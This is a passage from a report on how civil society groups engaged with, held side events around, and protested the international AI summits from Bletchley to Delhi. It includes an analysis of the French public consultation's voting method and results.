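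The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net was among the critics of the Paris summit. Afterwards it described promises of €109 billion in private capital, much of it for data centres. Macron told investors that he had received their message and would cut red tape, while parliament was debating a bill that the group said would bypass local planning and environmental protections. The group pointed to Marseille, where the growth of data centres had delayed a plan to supply docked cruise ships with electricity, so the ships went on polluting a nearby district. Macron argued that France had to "reduce the gap" with its competitors. Many governments would agree with him, but people in Marseille may reasonably ask who decided that they should live with the pollution.

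### The wrong risks

Sunak defended the focus on extreme risks in a speech a few days before Bletchley. He said people need not lose sleep over them, but the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about. Russ Shaw, who runs the industry network London Tech Advocates, told Computer Weekly that governments tend to get "caught up in the here and now", so a meeting about later dangers fills a gap. Ian Hogarth, who led the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, conceded at the summit that nobody in the room knew how the next increases in computing power would translate into capabilities or harms.

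Abeba Birhane, an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation, called existential risks "non-existent issues" at a fringe event the day before the summit and said that talk of them helped developers evade responsibility. The letter's signatories argued more cautiously that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which holds even if the future risks are serious. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that any discussion framed around risk might suit companies too well, because it starts from what the technology could do badly rather than from how to protect people.

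By the time of the Paris summit, the host had largely shifted its focus from extreme risks to investment and adoption, not to present harms. Amnesty International France (2025) predicted beforehand that the summit would largely ignore discrimination and restrictions on freedom, and called it a fine shop window for the future. Some campaigners were still criticising the Bletchley summit's focus on extreme risks. Amnesty and the French Human Rights League (LDH) called existential risks a distraction in an article for Le Monde, summarised in European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system of exploitation* (2025). In Paris, money was surely a bigger distraction from present harms.

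Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, the directors of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, attended the Paris summit. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they wrote that one of the critics' concerns, the environmental impact of AI, had entered international politics and was "there to stay". They also welcomed Current AI, a new initiative to fund AI in the public interest. But they thought the summit's dominant message was that Europe needed bigger models, more data centres and lighter rules.

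In Delhi, rights groups objected to the host's own conduct. Five days before the summit opened, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group on extremism, published a joint report. *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which introduces the report, describes an AI-generated video, posted by the Assam branch of Modi's party, of the state's chief minister shooting at two visibly Muslim men. It also describes police use of facial recognition without independent oversight, and a planned tool in Maharashtra to identify supposed illegal immigrants by the way they speak. Amnesty cited its own research from the state of Telangana, where an automated system had shut thousands of people out of welfare. Host governments are unlikely to schedule sessions on their own police, so the summit was most useful for publicizing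 such abuses because foreign journalists would be in Delhi.

### Voluntary promises in place of law

Groups at all four summits asked for binding rules. Sunak gave the standard reply before the first summit, in the speech that Computer Weekly reported. He asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet "fully understand". He wanted to build expertise inside government first, and had put £100 million into a taskforce for this.

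The dissenting attendees at Bletchley answered that there was already a decade of evidence on the harms of existing systems, and that the need for research in some areas was no reason to wait in others. The two sides were partly talking about different systems. Sunak's argument for waiting has some force for a model that nobody has built yet, but very little for software that sorts job applications or welfare claims, which regulators can examine today.

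Korea's science ministry wanted to prevent the abuse of deepfakes but opposed penalties in the country's pending AI bill, saying that excessive regulation might hold back the industry. The Korean groups could not see how the government would prevent abuse without imposing obligations. They also argued that international rules were needed alongside national ones, because companies could otherwise get round any single country's law.

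The same objection led AlgorithmWatch to stay out of the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which the French government launched at the Paris summit, even though the organisation cares about the subject. Müller and Spielkamp explained that the founding document contained no enforceable obligations and that they did not generally take part in "window-dressing". AlgorithmWatch instead joined a coalition of more than 100 civil society organisations on the same subject.

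After the Delhi summit, Amnesty's Guevara Rosas called the whole series "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections" and asked states to prohibit uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. A defender could reply that the summits were never meant to make law, and that shared language can later become legislation. Gupta, a critic, tested that second claim against one case. When India chaired the G20 in 2023, governments adopted a framework for digital public services that included commitments on human rights and transparency. In the same period the Indian government, which had championed the framework, passed a data protection law that lets it exempt public bodies and, according to transparency campaigners, weakens the right to information.

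### Whether to engage at all

If the summits do so little, a small organisation may be better off working elsewhere. French groups acted on that view in early 2025 by forming Hiatus, a coalition against the mass deployment of AI. More than twenty organisations backed its article in Le Monde, *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025). The first signatories of its manifesto, *AI against human, social and environmental rights* (2025), included LDH, a farming cooperative, a group of activist scientists, and officials of two trade unions.

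In La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World*, the signatories say AI depends on huge stores of data and capital held by a few multinationals, and on ever more chips, minerals, water and energy. They say its effects include the exploitation of workers in poorer countries, the loss of skills in many trades and tighter control by managers. They see the EU's AI Act as a law to promote a market, and they think Europe has probably already lost the race it is spending public money on. They demand democratic control and "a drastic limitation" of AI's uses.

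heise online's *"Hiatus" coalition calls for resistance against AI* described this as resistance to AI itself as well as to the summit. The manifesto is slightly less sweeping, since its signatories allow that some applications might serve the general interest, and they planned to turn their demands into policy over the following months. What they refused was the summit's assumption that AI will spread and that politics can only manage the consequences.

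Refusal let teachers, farmers and digital rights campaigners say what they thought without softening it for a host, and no government could cite their presence as support. But "drastic limitation" doesn't specify which uses should stop, so even a sympathetic official couldn't act on it. In *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?*, the engineer and blogger Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2025) generally agreed with the organisations but thought they had missed their target by giving AI too large a role. If he is right, a hospital that has lost its staff to budget cuts will still lack them after it switches off the software. LDH joined Hiatus in its refusal but also signed Amnesty's call to put human rights at the centre of AI regulation.

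A month before the Delhi summit, AI Now Institute and two partners, the Indian research group Aapti Institute and The Maybe, publicly asked, "Should we even engage?" One reason not to, they wrote, was that campaigns against AI companies were most effective at the national and local level, especially over data centres. Another was that the summits were opaque and their channels for participation were often a formality.

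They argued for engaging because each summit had started a debate that its host did not control. Bletchley's focus on existential risk had led to a debate about present harms, and the French theme of AI in the public interest had let campaigners raise competition policy. But they acknowledged that the effect was limited, writing that the lasting news story from Paris was Macron boasting about French companies.

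They therefore proposed to contest the summit's vocabulary in a series of interviews called "Reframing Impact", taking words from the Delhi programme and asking what each would require in practice. "Democratisation" could mean that everyone gets a chatbot, or that a few companies lose control of data and computing power. "Linguistic diversity" could mean selling the dominant products in more languages, or paying for local alternatives. On "openness", they pointed to India's open protocol for digital payments, where Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe now dominate. The twelve interviewees included the writer Naomi Klein on climate and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on "frugal AI".

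An organisation can do this cheaply and without a summit pass, but a host can easily ignore it. In March, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) found in *Beyond Impact Lingo* that abstract commitments to impact "had little effect on outcomes". Governments and companies had made vague pledges about adoption while announcing new data centres on the sidelines. They thought it had worked to counter talk of the "future of work" with data workers' own stories, and to resist data centres locally in Chile, Canada and the United States. Neither tactic depends on a summit, so their evidence for their own approach also supports the case for staying away.

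The best argument for attending the summits is that claims made there otherwise go unanswered. Alanoca and Okolo give the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in Delhi that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", playing down AI's energy use. Okolo had signed the attendees' statement at Bletchley and, after Delhi, was still asking for civil society to help design the Geneva agenda. But critics can only answer Altman from the same stage or in the same meeting, and most of those who travelled to Delhi had access to neither.

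Whether a group should take part in a summit depends on what it wants. Residents fighting a data centre need their planning authority and lose almost nothing by skipping Geneva. An organisation that wants independent testing of frontier models has fewer alternatives, because the companies and governments concerned are seldom in the same place. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* shows how much work full engagement can take. The coalition and its Indian partner held meetings in cities including Buenos Aires and Barcelona before their main event in Delhi. AlgorithmWatch took a less demanding approach in Paris, where its directors attended, said what they thought and declined to put their name to an initiative they did not believe in. These options are open only to groups that can get in, and the six Korean organisations could not.

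## Side events, fringe programmes and counter-summits

At every summit except Seoul, many groups that could not get in held their own meetings nearby. By 2026 there were hundreds of such events, and they let far more outsiders speak than the official track did. It is much harder to show that the people drafting the declarations took account of what was said there.

### How a side event works

The *Charter for the official recognition of Side-Events of the AI Action Summit* set out the French organisers' rules for side events at the Paris summit. A group that wanted recognition submitted a description of its event, its topics and its conditions of entry, and a committee from the summit team decided whether to recognise it. Approved events could use the summit's logo. Their organisers had to admit people free of charge, bear all the costs and expect no help from the French government. They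 also agreed to "promote the AI Action Summit and its objectives", and the summit team could withdraw recognition if they broke the charter.

The timetable gave side events little chance to influence the Paris statement. Apart from evening events, all official side events had to take place on 11 February, the day of the leaders' plenary, and their organisers submitted a paper on the results only afterwards. By then EU governments had already voted on the statement, and the procedure had no step for getting a panel's conclusions to negotiators in time.

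A side event's conclusions can also reach governments informally. An official in the audience may take a note back to the ministry, press coverage may worry a minister, or the organisers may send their report to the next host. A meeting held earlier, and jointly with the host, has a better chance of influencing the summit. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* describes a round table with the British technology ministry on 12 October 2023, almost three weeks before Bletchley, which was supposed to feed directly into the summit's planning. But that round table was private. A host is more likely to listen to a small invited group at the planning stage than to a public meeting in summit week, so the events that are open to most people tend to have the least influence on the summit's text.

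When the host does not pay, organisers need sponsors or a free room. Law firms lent rooms in Paris. Google and Amazon were among the sponsors of a large event in Delhi, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, helped to fund one in Paris. The sponsors did not necessarily choose the speakers, but groups that refuse company money have fewer ways to hold a large event, and the companies' fiercest critics are the most likely to refuse it.

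Side events also differ in how they relate to the host. Complementary events are independent but friendly, and add people or subjects that the host left out. The host recognises accredited events, and their organisers accept its conditions. Oppositional events, often called counter-summits, contest the summit's premises or its right to set the agenda. The same organisation may run more than one kind. Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the protest letter before Bletchley, ran an unofficial symposium in Paris on 8 February 2025 and was a partner in an accredited event three days later.

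### Bletchley and Seoul

The main event complementing the Bletchley summit was the AI Fringe, which ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, mostly at the British Library in London. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) lists a theme for each day. The first two days were about widening the conversation and what AI safety means in practice. The next two covered biology, culture, climate, work, law and democracy, and the last was about what should happen next. The programme therefore covered much that the government had left off the Bletchley agenda.

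Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, organised the Fringe, according to the researcher Gina Neff's diary of the week for MCTD, a Cambridge University centre on technology and democracy. The two dozen or so partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Alan Turing Institute. None was a trade union, although work was one of the themes. The stated goals were to bring together the views of industry, civil society and academia, to give all communities a platform, including "those historically underrepresented", and to improve understanding of AI so that organisations could benefit from it.

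AI Fringe later published a report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, with separate chapters from academics, civil society, industry and the People's Panel, eleven members of the public who had followed the sessions. Civil society groups wanted comprehensive legislation and wrote that voluntary codes do not make companies put safety first. The companies preferred rules for particular uses of AI, which regulators would develop in close partnership with them. Both groups wanted regulators to have more resources and authority. The companies, like campaigners, were impatient with the summit's focus on extreme risks. They urged the government to prioritise AI's present effects, partly because they thought this would encourage people to adopt the technology.

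The government was happy to be associated with the Fringe. Donelan, the technology secretary, spoke there on the first day, the same day the protest letter to Sunak came out. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, Donelan (2023) called such events "absolutely crucial" for making broader society's voices heard. But most of the speech was about the government's own plans, and Donelan did not explain how those voices would reach Bletchley.

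The Fringe may have offered better access than the summit to the regulators who enforce existing law. On 2 November, while ministers met at Bletchley, officials from Britain's competition, communications, financial and data protection regulators took part in a Fringe panel at the British Library, according to the forum through which the four cooperate (DRCF, 2023). Cori Crider of the legal campaign group Foxglove complained in The Citizens' *The People's AI Summit* that no regulator was at the summit itself.

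The organisers of the Fringe believed that it had some influence on policy. They were encouraged that the government's response to a consultation on its AI white paper included issues from the week, such as bias, privacy and skills. This is weak evidence of influence, because others had been raising the same issues for years. It also concerns British policy, not the summit's declaration.

The AI and Society Forum took place in London on 31 October, after an attempt to change the Bletchley summit had failed. Coldicutt (2023) wrote in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* that many people in civil society had spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more transparent. The government's press release announcing the summit had quoted five companies and nobody from academia or civil society. By October, Coldicutt did not expect challenge to be welcome there. Her organisation, Promising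 Trouble, therefore offered 154 free tickets to the forum to campaigners, activists and others without a big institution behind them.

About 150 people came. Coldicutt (2023), in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires*, counted 40 contributors and 18 sessions, on subjects such as AI at borders, automation in education and labour organising. Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, came for an afternoon conversation. He heard from critics the day before the summit, but probably too late to affect the text of the Bletchley Declaration, which Australia endorsed.

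In a 45-minute workshop at the Forum, participants planned the summit they would have preferred. Freeguard describes the session in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* Connected by Data gave participants twelve themes from a parliamentary committee's report, including bias, privacy and existential risk, and added a few of its own. Participants thought the themes focused on things more than people, and suggested others. They chose to develop five: people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth. None of these was on the committee's list. One group wanted a treaty on regulatory standards, and another wanted computing power to become a basic utility. Asked for a five-word lesson for Bletchley, one participant answered "I don't feel represented there".

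The Citizens, the non-profit that had pressed the government for its guest list, was openly hostile to the summit and held an online "People's Summit for AI Safety" on 30 October. Speakers included Amba Kak of AI Now, the computer scientist Deb Raji and Gale Anne Hurd, who produced *The Terminator*. AI Now kept its place at the official summit even though Kak spoke at the rival event. The People's Summit was designed for the press as much as for the public, and journalists could arrange interviews in advance. The Citizens also targeted people in and around Bletchley Park with AI-generated adverts that accused Sunak of letting technology platforms set the agenda.

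There were few side events around the Seoul summit. Smith (2024) reported in *AI Fringe 2024* that the AI Fringe returned for half a day on 5 June 2024, with two panels. The summit had ended two weeks earlier, and the closing address was about the next summit, in France. Organisers probably had less time to prepare because Seoul came only six months after Bletchley, and less of an in-person event to plan around because its leaders met online.

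### Paris: from the École normale supérieure to the counter-summit

France included side events in its plan for the week of 6–11 February 2025, which opened with a scientific conference and a cultural weekend. The French foreign ministry counted about 100 preparatory events around the world and expected more than 100 events on 11 February alone. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, put that day's total at 70 or more. According to *Shaping the Future of AI Governance*, three of that day's events were held at the headquarters of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and their organisers included a UN human rights project and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

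The École normale supérieure (ENS), one of France's most selective universities, had unusually close ties to the host because Anne Bouverot led the summit and chaired the university's board. Fondation ENS's *AI in the city* describes an assembly of about 70 students who spent 10 and 11 February questioning experts and drafting a plan for governing AI. Frédéric Worms, the university's director, told them that experts and policymakers would carry their work forward. But the students were due to finish on the day of the leaders' plenary, so their plan could only affect later decisions. That evening Prime Minister François Bayrou opened a debate at the ENS on digital monopolies and democracy, with Bouverot, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

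Civil society groups held an accredited event on 11 February at the offices of a law firm. Renaissance Numérique, Wikimedia France, the campaign group Avaaz and others brought together close to 100 experts to discuss how to include civil society in AI governance. They began a "wish list" for the organisers of the next summit, which was realistic given how late it was to influence this one. Renaissance Numérique's account mentions no minister at this event, but the French labour minister closed one that OpenAI held the same day. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, had attended a day on citizens and AI on 7 February, but two state advisory bodies had organised it. In this small sample, ministers attended events organised by public institutions, a famous university or a leading AI company.

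The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS) was held outside the official programme as "an unofficial side event" (PAIRS, 2025). It consisted of a two-hour online session on 30 January and a full day in Paris on 8 February. Davies (2025) wrote in *Participatory AI Research & Practice Symposium* that its purpose was to present research on public participation in developing and governing AI, including "what can go wrong". The French charter would not have allowed recognition of a daytime event on 8 February. The panel on "Participation, Power and Resistance", listed in PAIRS's *Agenda 8th Feb* (2025), would also have been an awkward fit with a duty to promote the summit. The organisers webcast the day and left the recordings online, so people who could not afford to travel to Paris could still follow it.

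The counter-summit met on the afternoon of 10 February at the Théâtre de la Concorde, less than a kilometre from the Grand Palais. The philosopher Éric Sadin devised it and the journalists' union SNJ co-organised it, according to Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025), a statement of support from 19 organisations of translators, illustrators, screenwriters, composers and other creators. Its seven themes were the environment, education, public services, writing, information, image and voice. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025) announced about twenty speakers, including teachers, dubbing actors and trade unionists, and reported that the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, was expected to attend.

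Sadin explained the idea in an article for Green Left, an Australian left-wing newspaper. He wanted people from many trades to describe what AI had already done to their work, because he thought entrepreneurs and engineers could not be judges of their own products. Each trade would then draft a charter of minimum demands without waiting for legislators, whom he considered dazzled by innovation and worn down by lobbyists. The counter-summit therefore had a purpose independent of the official summit, since a union can present a charter to an employer regardless of what governments declare.

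Sadin also criticised people who accepted the summit's terms and wanted a say in it. Organisations that collect royalties for artists were asking for payment when companies use their members' work in generative AI. He thought this demand seemed legitimate but accepted the systems that were taking over human creativity. His position is consistent, but it leaves little to negotiate. Many working artists would probably rather be paid, and a translator whose fees have already fallen may not be able to wait for the larger argument to be won.

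### Delhi: 793 events and one large convening

Gupta attributed 40% of Delhi's 793 public events to government bodies, including sessions that state governments' IT departments helped to organise. He attributed another 35% to companies and industry associations, including events by chambers of commerce that were also sponsors. Few high-level plenary titles used rights language, while "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout the agenda.

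This count is rough. Gupta published it on 15 February, the day before the summit opened, so it covers planned events, and he does not explain how he classified those with several organisers. A count of organisers also would not show whether a government department had invited a critic to its panel. Sinha, who cited the analysis, took it to cover side events as well as the official programme, so the 793 may mix the two. Even so, such errors would not close the gap. If one in ten of the events Gupta assigned to governments and industry belonged to someone else, those two groups would still have organised about two-thirds of the total.

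Sinha used the analysis to argue that India's talk of "democratisation" had not given more space to rights, privacy and discrimination. The figures show that governments and companies still controlled most of the programme, even though the summit was open to the public. They do not establish whether those topics got more space than in Paris, because nobody seems to have made a similar count for that summit.

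The Global Network Initiative and its partner, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, began talking to the Indian government in March 2025, almost a year before the summit. They held seven events of their own between June and December, in cities including Oslo and Cape Town, and the government accredited four of them. Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* also records support for 52 civil society leaders, most from the Global Majority, to attend the summit. Few could have paid their own way that week, when some Delhi hotel rooms cost $6,000 a night, according to Gupta.

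On 16 February the two organisations held a closed forum for nearly 300 people from universities, civil society and funders, without governments or companies. The next day they held a public convening, which the Indian government recognised as an official satellite event. *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026) reports 500 participants, about 120 speakers and 21 sessions, while the Global Network Initiative reports more than 400 participants for the second day. The higher figure may include people who came only on the first day.

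The Global Network Initiative also published a breakdown of who came to the public convening, which no host has done for a summit since Seoul. It covers 360 people, including 144 from civil society, 55 from foundations, 46 from governments, 37 from companies and 36 from universities, but has no category for trade unions. Few side events bring together dozens of officials and their critics, as this one did. A separate breakdown by region lists about 98 people from South Asia, 71 from North America and 56 from Africa, so more came from North America than from Africa even though the event put the Global Majority first.

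PAIRS came to Delhi too, this time with the Aapti Institute as co-organiser. In *Dreams and Realities in Modi's AI Impact Summit*, Ganesh (2026), a Cambridge researcher who attended, put the number of side events at 300 and wished PAIRS did not have to "remain a fringe event". She thought many people at the main venue would have been interested in its research, but also saw some value in politely ignoring the hype. She concluded that the summit was really about policy and investment, which made it frustrating for anyone who wanted a nuanced conversation.

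### Building networks or absorbing dissent

Side events can be defended for the contacts and press coverage they produce, and there is decent evidence for both. Before the Paris summit, civil society groups used a shared calendar, Computer Says Maybe's *AI Summit Crowdsourcing Calendar*, to coordinate their events and report releases. The day after the summit, about 30 experts from these groups met for a "recovery brunch" to plan further work together. PAIRS, which began alongside the summit, has continued since. Connected by Data's *PAIRS* describes the Delhi edition and a booth on public participation that a coalition ran at a UN-backed AI conference in Geneva in July 2026.

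The counter-summit drew a lot of press coverage for an event that lasted one afternoon in a theatre. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) opened with a sentence covering both Macron's call for investment and the unions' objections, then gave most of its space to the unions. Journalists who had come to Paris to cover Macron were a short walk from Sadin's speakers.

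A more sceptical view is that side events absorb dissent by giving critics a venue, an audience and official branding, all away from any decision-making. Donelan's praise for the Fringe fits this view, as does the French duty to promote the summit. Delhi fits it best, because the Indian government recognised the convening of 17 February as an official event, but the organisers kept civil society out of the summit two days later.

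How far this matters depends on what a group gave up. Coldicutt's colleagues had already tried to change Bletchley and failed, so they gave up no influence for the Forum. An organisation with real contacts in the host government risks more if it spends months and most of its budget on a large event instead of pressing officials over the text. The Global Network Initiative's account of its effect on the summit's outcomes supports this. It credits its work in two expert groups that helped to shape companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI, and makes no such claim for the convening.

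## Asking the public: the People's Panel and the French consultation

Most people at the summits and their side events work on AI or represent an organisation with a position on it. Two groups tried to find out what the wider public thought. In 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data brought together eleven members of the public during the week of the Bletchley summit. A year later, a coalition in France asked one question online and collected more than 120,000 votes on people's answers.

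### Eleven people in the week of Bletchley

The City AM opinion writer asked the British minister for AI how the government planned to encourage public participation. The minister pointed to exercises the government had already run. A survey for the national AI strategy had received over 400 responses, and a consultation on AI regulation had heard from over 400 individuals and organisations. Such exercises mostly reach people who already follow AI policy.

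The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that specialises in random selection, recruited the members of Connected by Data's People's Panel on AI. In sortition, organisers usually invite a large number of people at random, then draw a small group from those who accept, balanced to resemble the population in characteristics such as age and gender. The panel had eleven members, according to *Let's give people power over AI*, the conveners' account for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity. All of them lived in England, so the panel did not cover the whole of the UK.

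The panel deliberated for four days. Members began by discussing the good and bad sides of AI they already encountered, such as smart speakers, social media feeds and job application websites. This let people with no technical background contribute from the start. They then questioned experts, went to events at the AI Fringe and followed the news from Bletchley. Some had arrived afraid of AI, and the conveners say that views changed during the week.

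The members presented their recommendations on 3 November (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The first was to create a global governing body for AI that included citizens. The summit had ended the day before, so the recommendations could not affect the Bletchley Declaration. Because the panel was designed to react to the summit, it could not report earlier. To influence the declaration, Connected by Data would have had to convene the members weeks earlier, without the Fringe's speakers to learn from.

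Davies also asked people who had followed the panel to fill in an anonymous evaluation survey. Their answers could help show whether the week was well run, but not whether any official acted on the results.

Eleven people are too few to represent a country statistically. Each member is 9% of the panel, so a six-to-five vote is almost no evidence of how England would divide. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a purely random draw of eleven has a 57% chance of including none of its members (0.95 to the power of 11). Balancing the draw can guarantee a place for some groups, but not all. The panel's conclusions are better evidence of what ordinary people may decide once they have had time and help to think about AI.

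### One question and 121,325 votes

The French consultation was far larger and required much less of each participant. Five organisations ran it in partnership with the French presidency: Make.org, an online consultation platform; Sciences Po, a Paris university; the AI and Society Institute at the ENS; the French Digital Council, an official advisory body; and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They asked, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" Some participants rejected the question's premise that AI could serve the public good.

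Participants could submit proposals and vote on other people's, choosing to agree, disagree or remain neutral. The official report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), gives the dates as 16 September to 4 November 2024 and lists 11,661 participants, 121,325 votes and 575 proposals, of which the organisers validated 502. The results page of the same name has the same totals for participants and votes, but lists 649 proposals and a start date of 18 September. The organisers do not explain either difference. The larger number of proposals may include some that moderators removed at an early stage.

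The 11,661 participants cast about ten votes each on average, and each validated proposal received about 240. Most participants therefore saw only a small part of the debate, and no proposal reached all of them.

### How a proposal became "popular" or "controversial"

The organisers first sorted the validated proposals by their share of the votes. They then applied a stricter test to remove borderline cases.

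| Category | First test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | More than 60% in favour | More than 63% in favour |
| Controversy | Fewer than 60% in favour and more than 15% against | Fewer than 55% in favour and more than 20% against |
| Rejected | More than 60% against | None |
| Low-frequency | More than 40% neutral | None |

Finally, analysts read the proposals that had passed and grouped similar ones together. This produced 15 "popular" ideas and 9 "controversial" ones.

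Suppose someone proposes that anyone refused a benefit by an algorithm should be able to have a person review the decision. Of 200 votes, 124 are in favour, 30 are against and 46 are neutral. With 62% in favour, the proposal passes the first test for consensus but fails the stricter one, so it does not count towards any popular idea. If three of the neutral voters had agreed, support would have reached 63.5% and the proposal would have passed both tests. The analysts might then have grouped it with other proposals for stronger legal rules.

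If the same proposal instead got 108 votes in favour, 48 against and 44 neutral, it would have 54% in favour and 24% against. It would then count as controversial, even though it had more than twice as many supporters as opponents. The results page describes controversial ideas as both strongly supported and strongly rejected, but the rule also includes proposals that most voters liked. A real proposal to help workers retrain for the age of AI was classed as controversial with 53% in favour and 29% against. A proposal to bring AI into hospital management to save money was also classed as controversial, with 28% in favour and 59% against, though two more percentage points of opposition would have put it among the rejected proposals.

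The rule also has gaps. A proposal with between 55% and 63% in favour could not appear in either final list, however many people voted on it. One with 58% in favour, 12% against and 30% neutral fits none of the four categories even at the first stage.

These cut-offs are too fine for the number of votes each proposal received. The standard 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in favour and n the number of votes. With 59% support and 240 votes, that is about six points either way. Even if its voters were a random sample of the participants, a proposal that 59% of all participants would have supported could easily have scored anything from 53% to 65%. It might therefore have been labelled controversial, popular or neither, depending on who happened to see it. Grouping the proposals reduces this problem, because an idea backed by thirty of them does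 not depend on any one result, though an idea backed by only five is less secure.

The results page describes a different method, in which Make.org's algorithm uses labels that voters could add, such as "Favourite", "Realistic" and "Nonsense!". The report's thresholds do not include these labels, so an outsider could not reproduce the results from the thresholds alone.

### What the voters wanted

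The most popular idea, drawn from 34 proposals, was to monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society, with 86% agreement. It was followed by common ethical rules and global governance (85%), protecting democracy from false information and foreign interference (84%), and stronger legal frameworks (81%). Participants wanted to limit AI's environmental impact, label AI-generated content and protect personal data. They supported using AI for medical diagnosis and for predicting natural disasters.

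The largest group of proposals, 56 in all, concerned using AI to simplify administrative procedures, and voters were divided on it. One version had 43% in favour and 43% against. Another, which recommended AI as a "cost killer" in public administration, had 40% in favour and 44% against. But voters liked the idea of gradually using AI in public services, with people still responsible for understanding what citizens need. They seem to have been reacting to the prospect of losing staff as much as to the technology.

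Support for stopping AI altogether was surprisingly high. A proposal to stop using it because of its "perverse uses" had 49% in favour and 39% against, and one to ban it outright had 44% in favour and 38% against. The organisers included the idea in the report's list of controversial proposals. But in their public summary, Make.org's *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, they left it out, and Make.org's founder, Axel Dauchez, described citizens as showing "constructive vigilance".

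The organisers also ended each of the report's six thematic chapters with a "prospective synthesis", an essay that is not based on the votes. In the education chapter, voters were divided over putting AI into school curricula, but the essay quotes a French Senate report's statement that the question is "no longer whether to make room for AI in education". A minister who skimmed the chapter could easily mistake that statement for a finding of the consultation.

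### The experts and their five priorities

Alongside the public vote, The Future Society led a separate consultation of experts. It describes them as more than 200 voices from academia, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit*, by OpenMined, a contributor to the consultation, refers to over 200 expert organisations, so it is unclear whether the figure counts people or institutions. Unions were included, although none had been on the guest lists for Bletchley or Seoul.

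Unlike the voters, the experts discussed how to implement proposals and coordinate the people involved. The Future Society considered their advice crucial in turning broad wishes into specific recommendations. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy-preserving software, advised on auditing AI systems without exposing private data or trade secrets. Specialists can judge whether an audit is feasible, but they also tend to recommend the kind of work they do.

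The organisers combined the two exercises into five priorities for the Paris summit, each with two deliverables.

| Priority | Proposed deliverables |
|---|---|
| Global governance involving all the main groups | An international scientific panel on AI risks; new ways to include civil society and the Global Majority |
| Shared standards for safe and responsible AI | A report card on companies' commitments; clear thresholds for oversight |
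| Universal access to AI education and training | A global initiative on AI education and critical thinking; an international task force on disruption to the labour market |
| Environmental sustainability | A "GreenAI Leaderboard" to track how sustainable models are; mandatory efficiency standards that auditors can check |
| AI that addresses existing public interest problems | An "AI Commons Initiative"; a global charter for public interest AI |

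Several of these requests were practical. A report card would have begun to fill one of the clearest gaps in the summit series: nobody monitors whether companies keep their promises. A government or a foundation could have paid for it without a treaty. The mandatory efficiency standards were more ambitious, because a non-binding declaration cannot oblige companies to meet them.

Some priorities followed the public vote closely. The proposed scientific panel, for example, was similar to participants' suggestion of regular reports on AI like those of the UN's climate science panel. Other priorities matched the vote less closely. The third called for universal access to AI education and training, but voters had agreed only on teaching people to use AI ethically and recognise its biases. They were divided over wider access to AI, its use in schools and general retraining programmes. They were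 also divided over using AI to solve public interest problems in general, so the organisers focused the fifth priority on healthcare, climate action and disinformation, where support was broad.

The idea of limiting AI to certain uses and sectors was a larger omission. It was the second-largest popular idea, with 27 proposals, and participants mentioned restrictions in recruitment, education and the arms sector. None of the ten deliverables would restrict AI in these fields. None would compensate artists for the use of their work either, although that was also a popular idea. A summit host would find a leaderboard easier to announce than a ban, and the experts may have chosen what seemed achievable.

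### From the website to the working groups

The French had a better plan than the British for getting results to officials. The organisers said they would analyse the results and submit them to the working groups preparing the summit. Their report on the public vote came out on 21 November 2024, eleven weeks before EU governments finished voting on the Paris statement. On 9 December they presented the combined results at the OECD's Paris headquarters to more than 100 leaders from government, industry, research and civil society.

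Nobody in government had publicly promised to answer the proposals. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, thanked the participants and said, "I am glad that they are calling us to action", but did not say which of the ten deliverables France would take up. Bouverot also chaired the ENS board, which probably helped the organisers get the government to listen but made them less independent of the people they were advising.

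The public consultation had three outside supporters: the insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent, and Fathom. There is no sign that they affected the votes. One proposal on the controversial list appeared under the name "Axa". It recommended training people to use AI and helping them understand how it could improve their performance. 45% of voters agreed and 38% disagreed. Voters could not be sure whether the proposal came from a company or a private individual, and the report's breakdown of participants has categories for citizens, academics and civil society but none for business.

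### Many quick votes or a few long conversations

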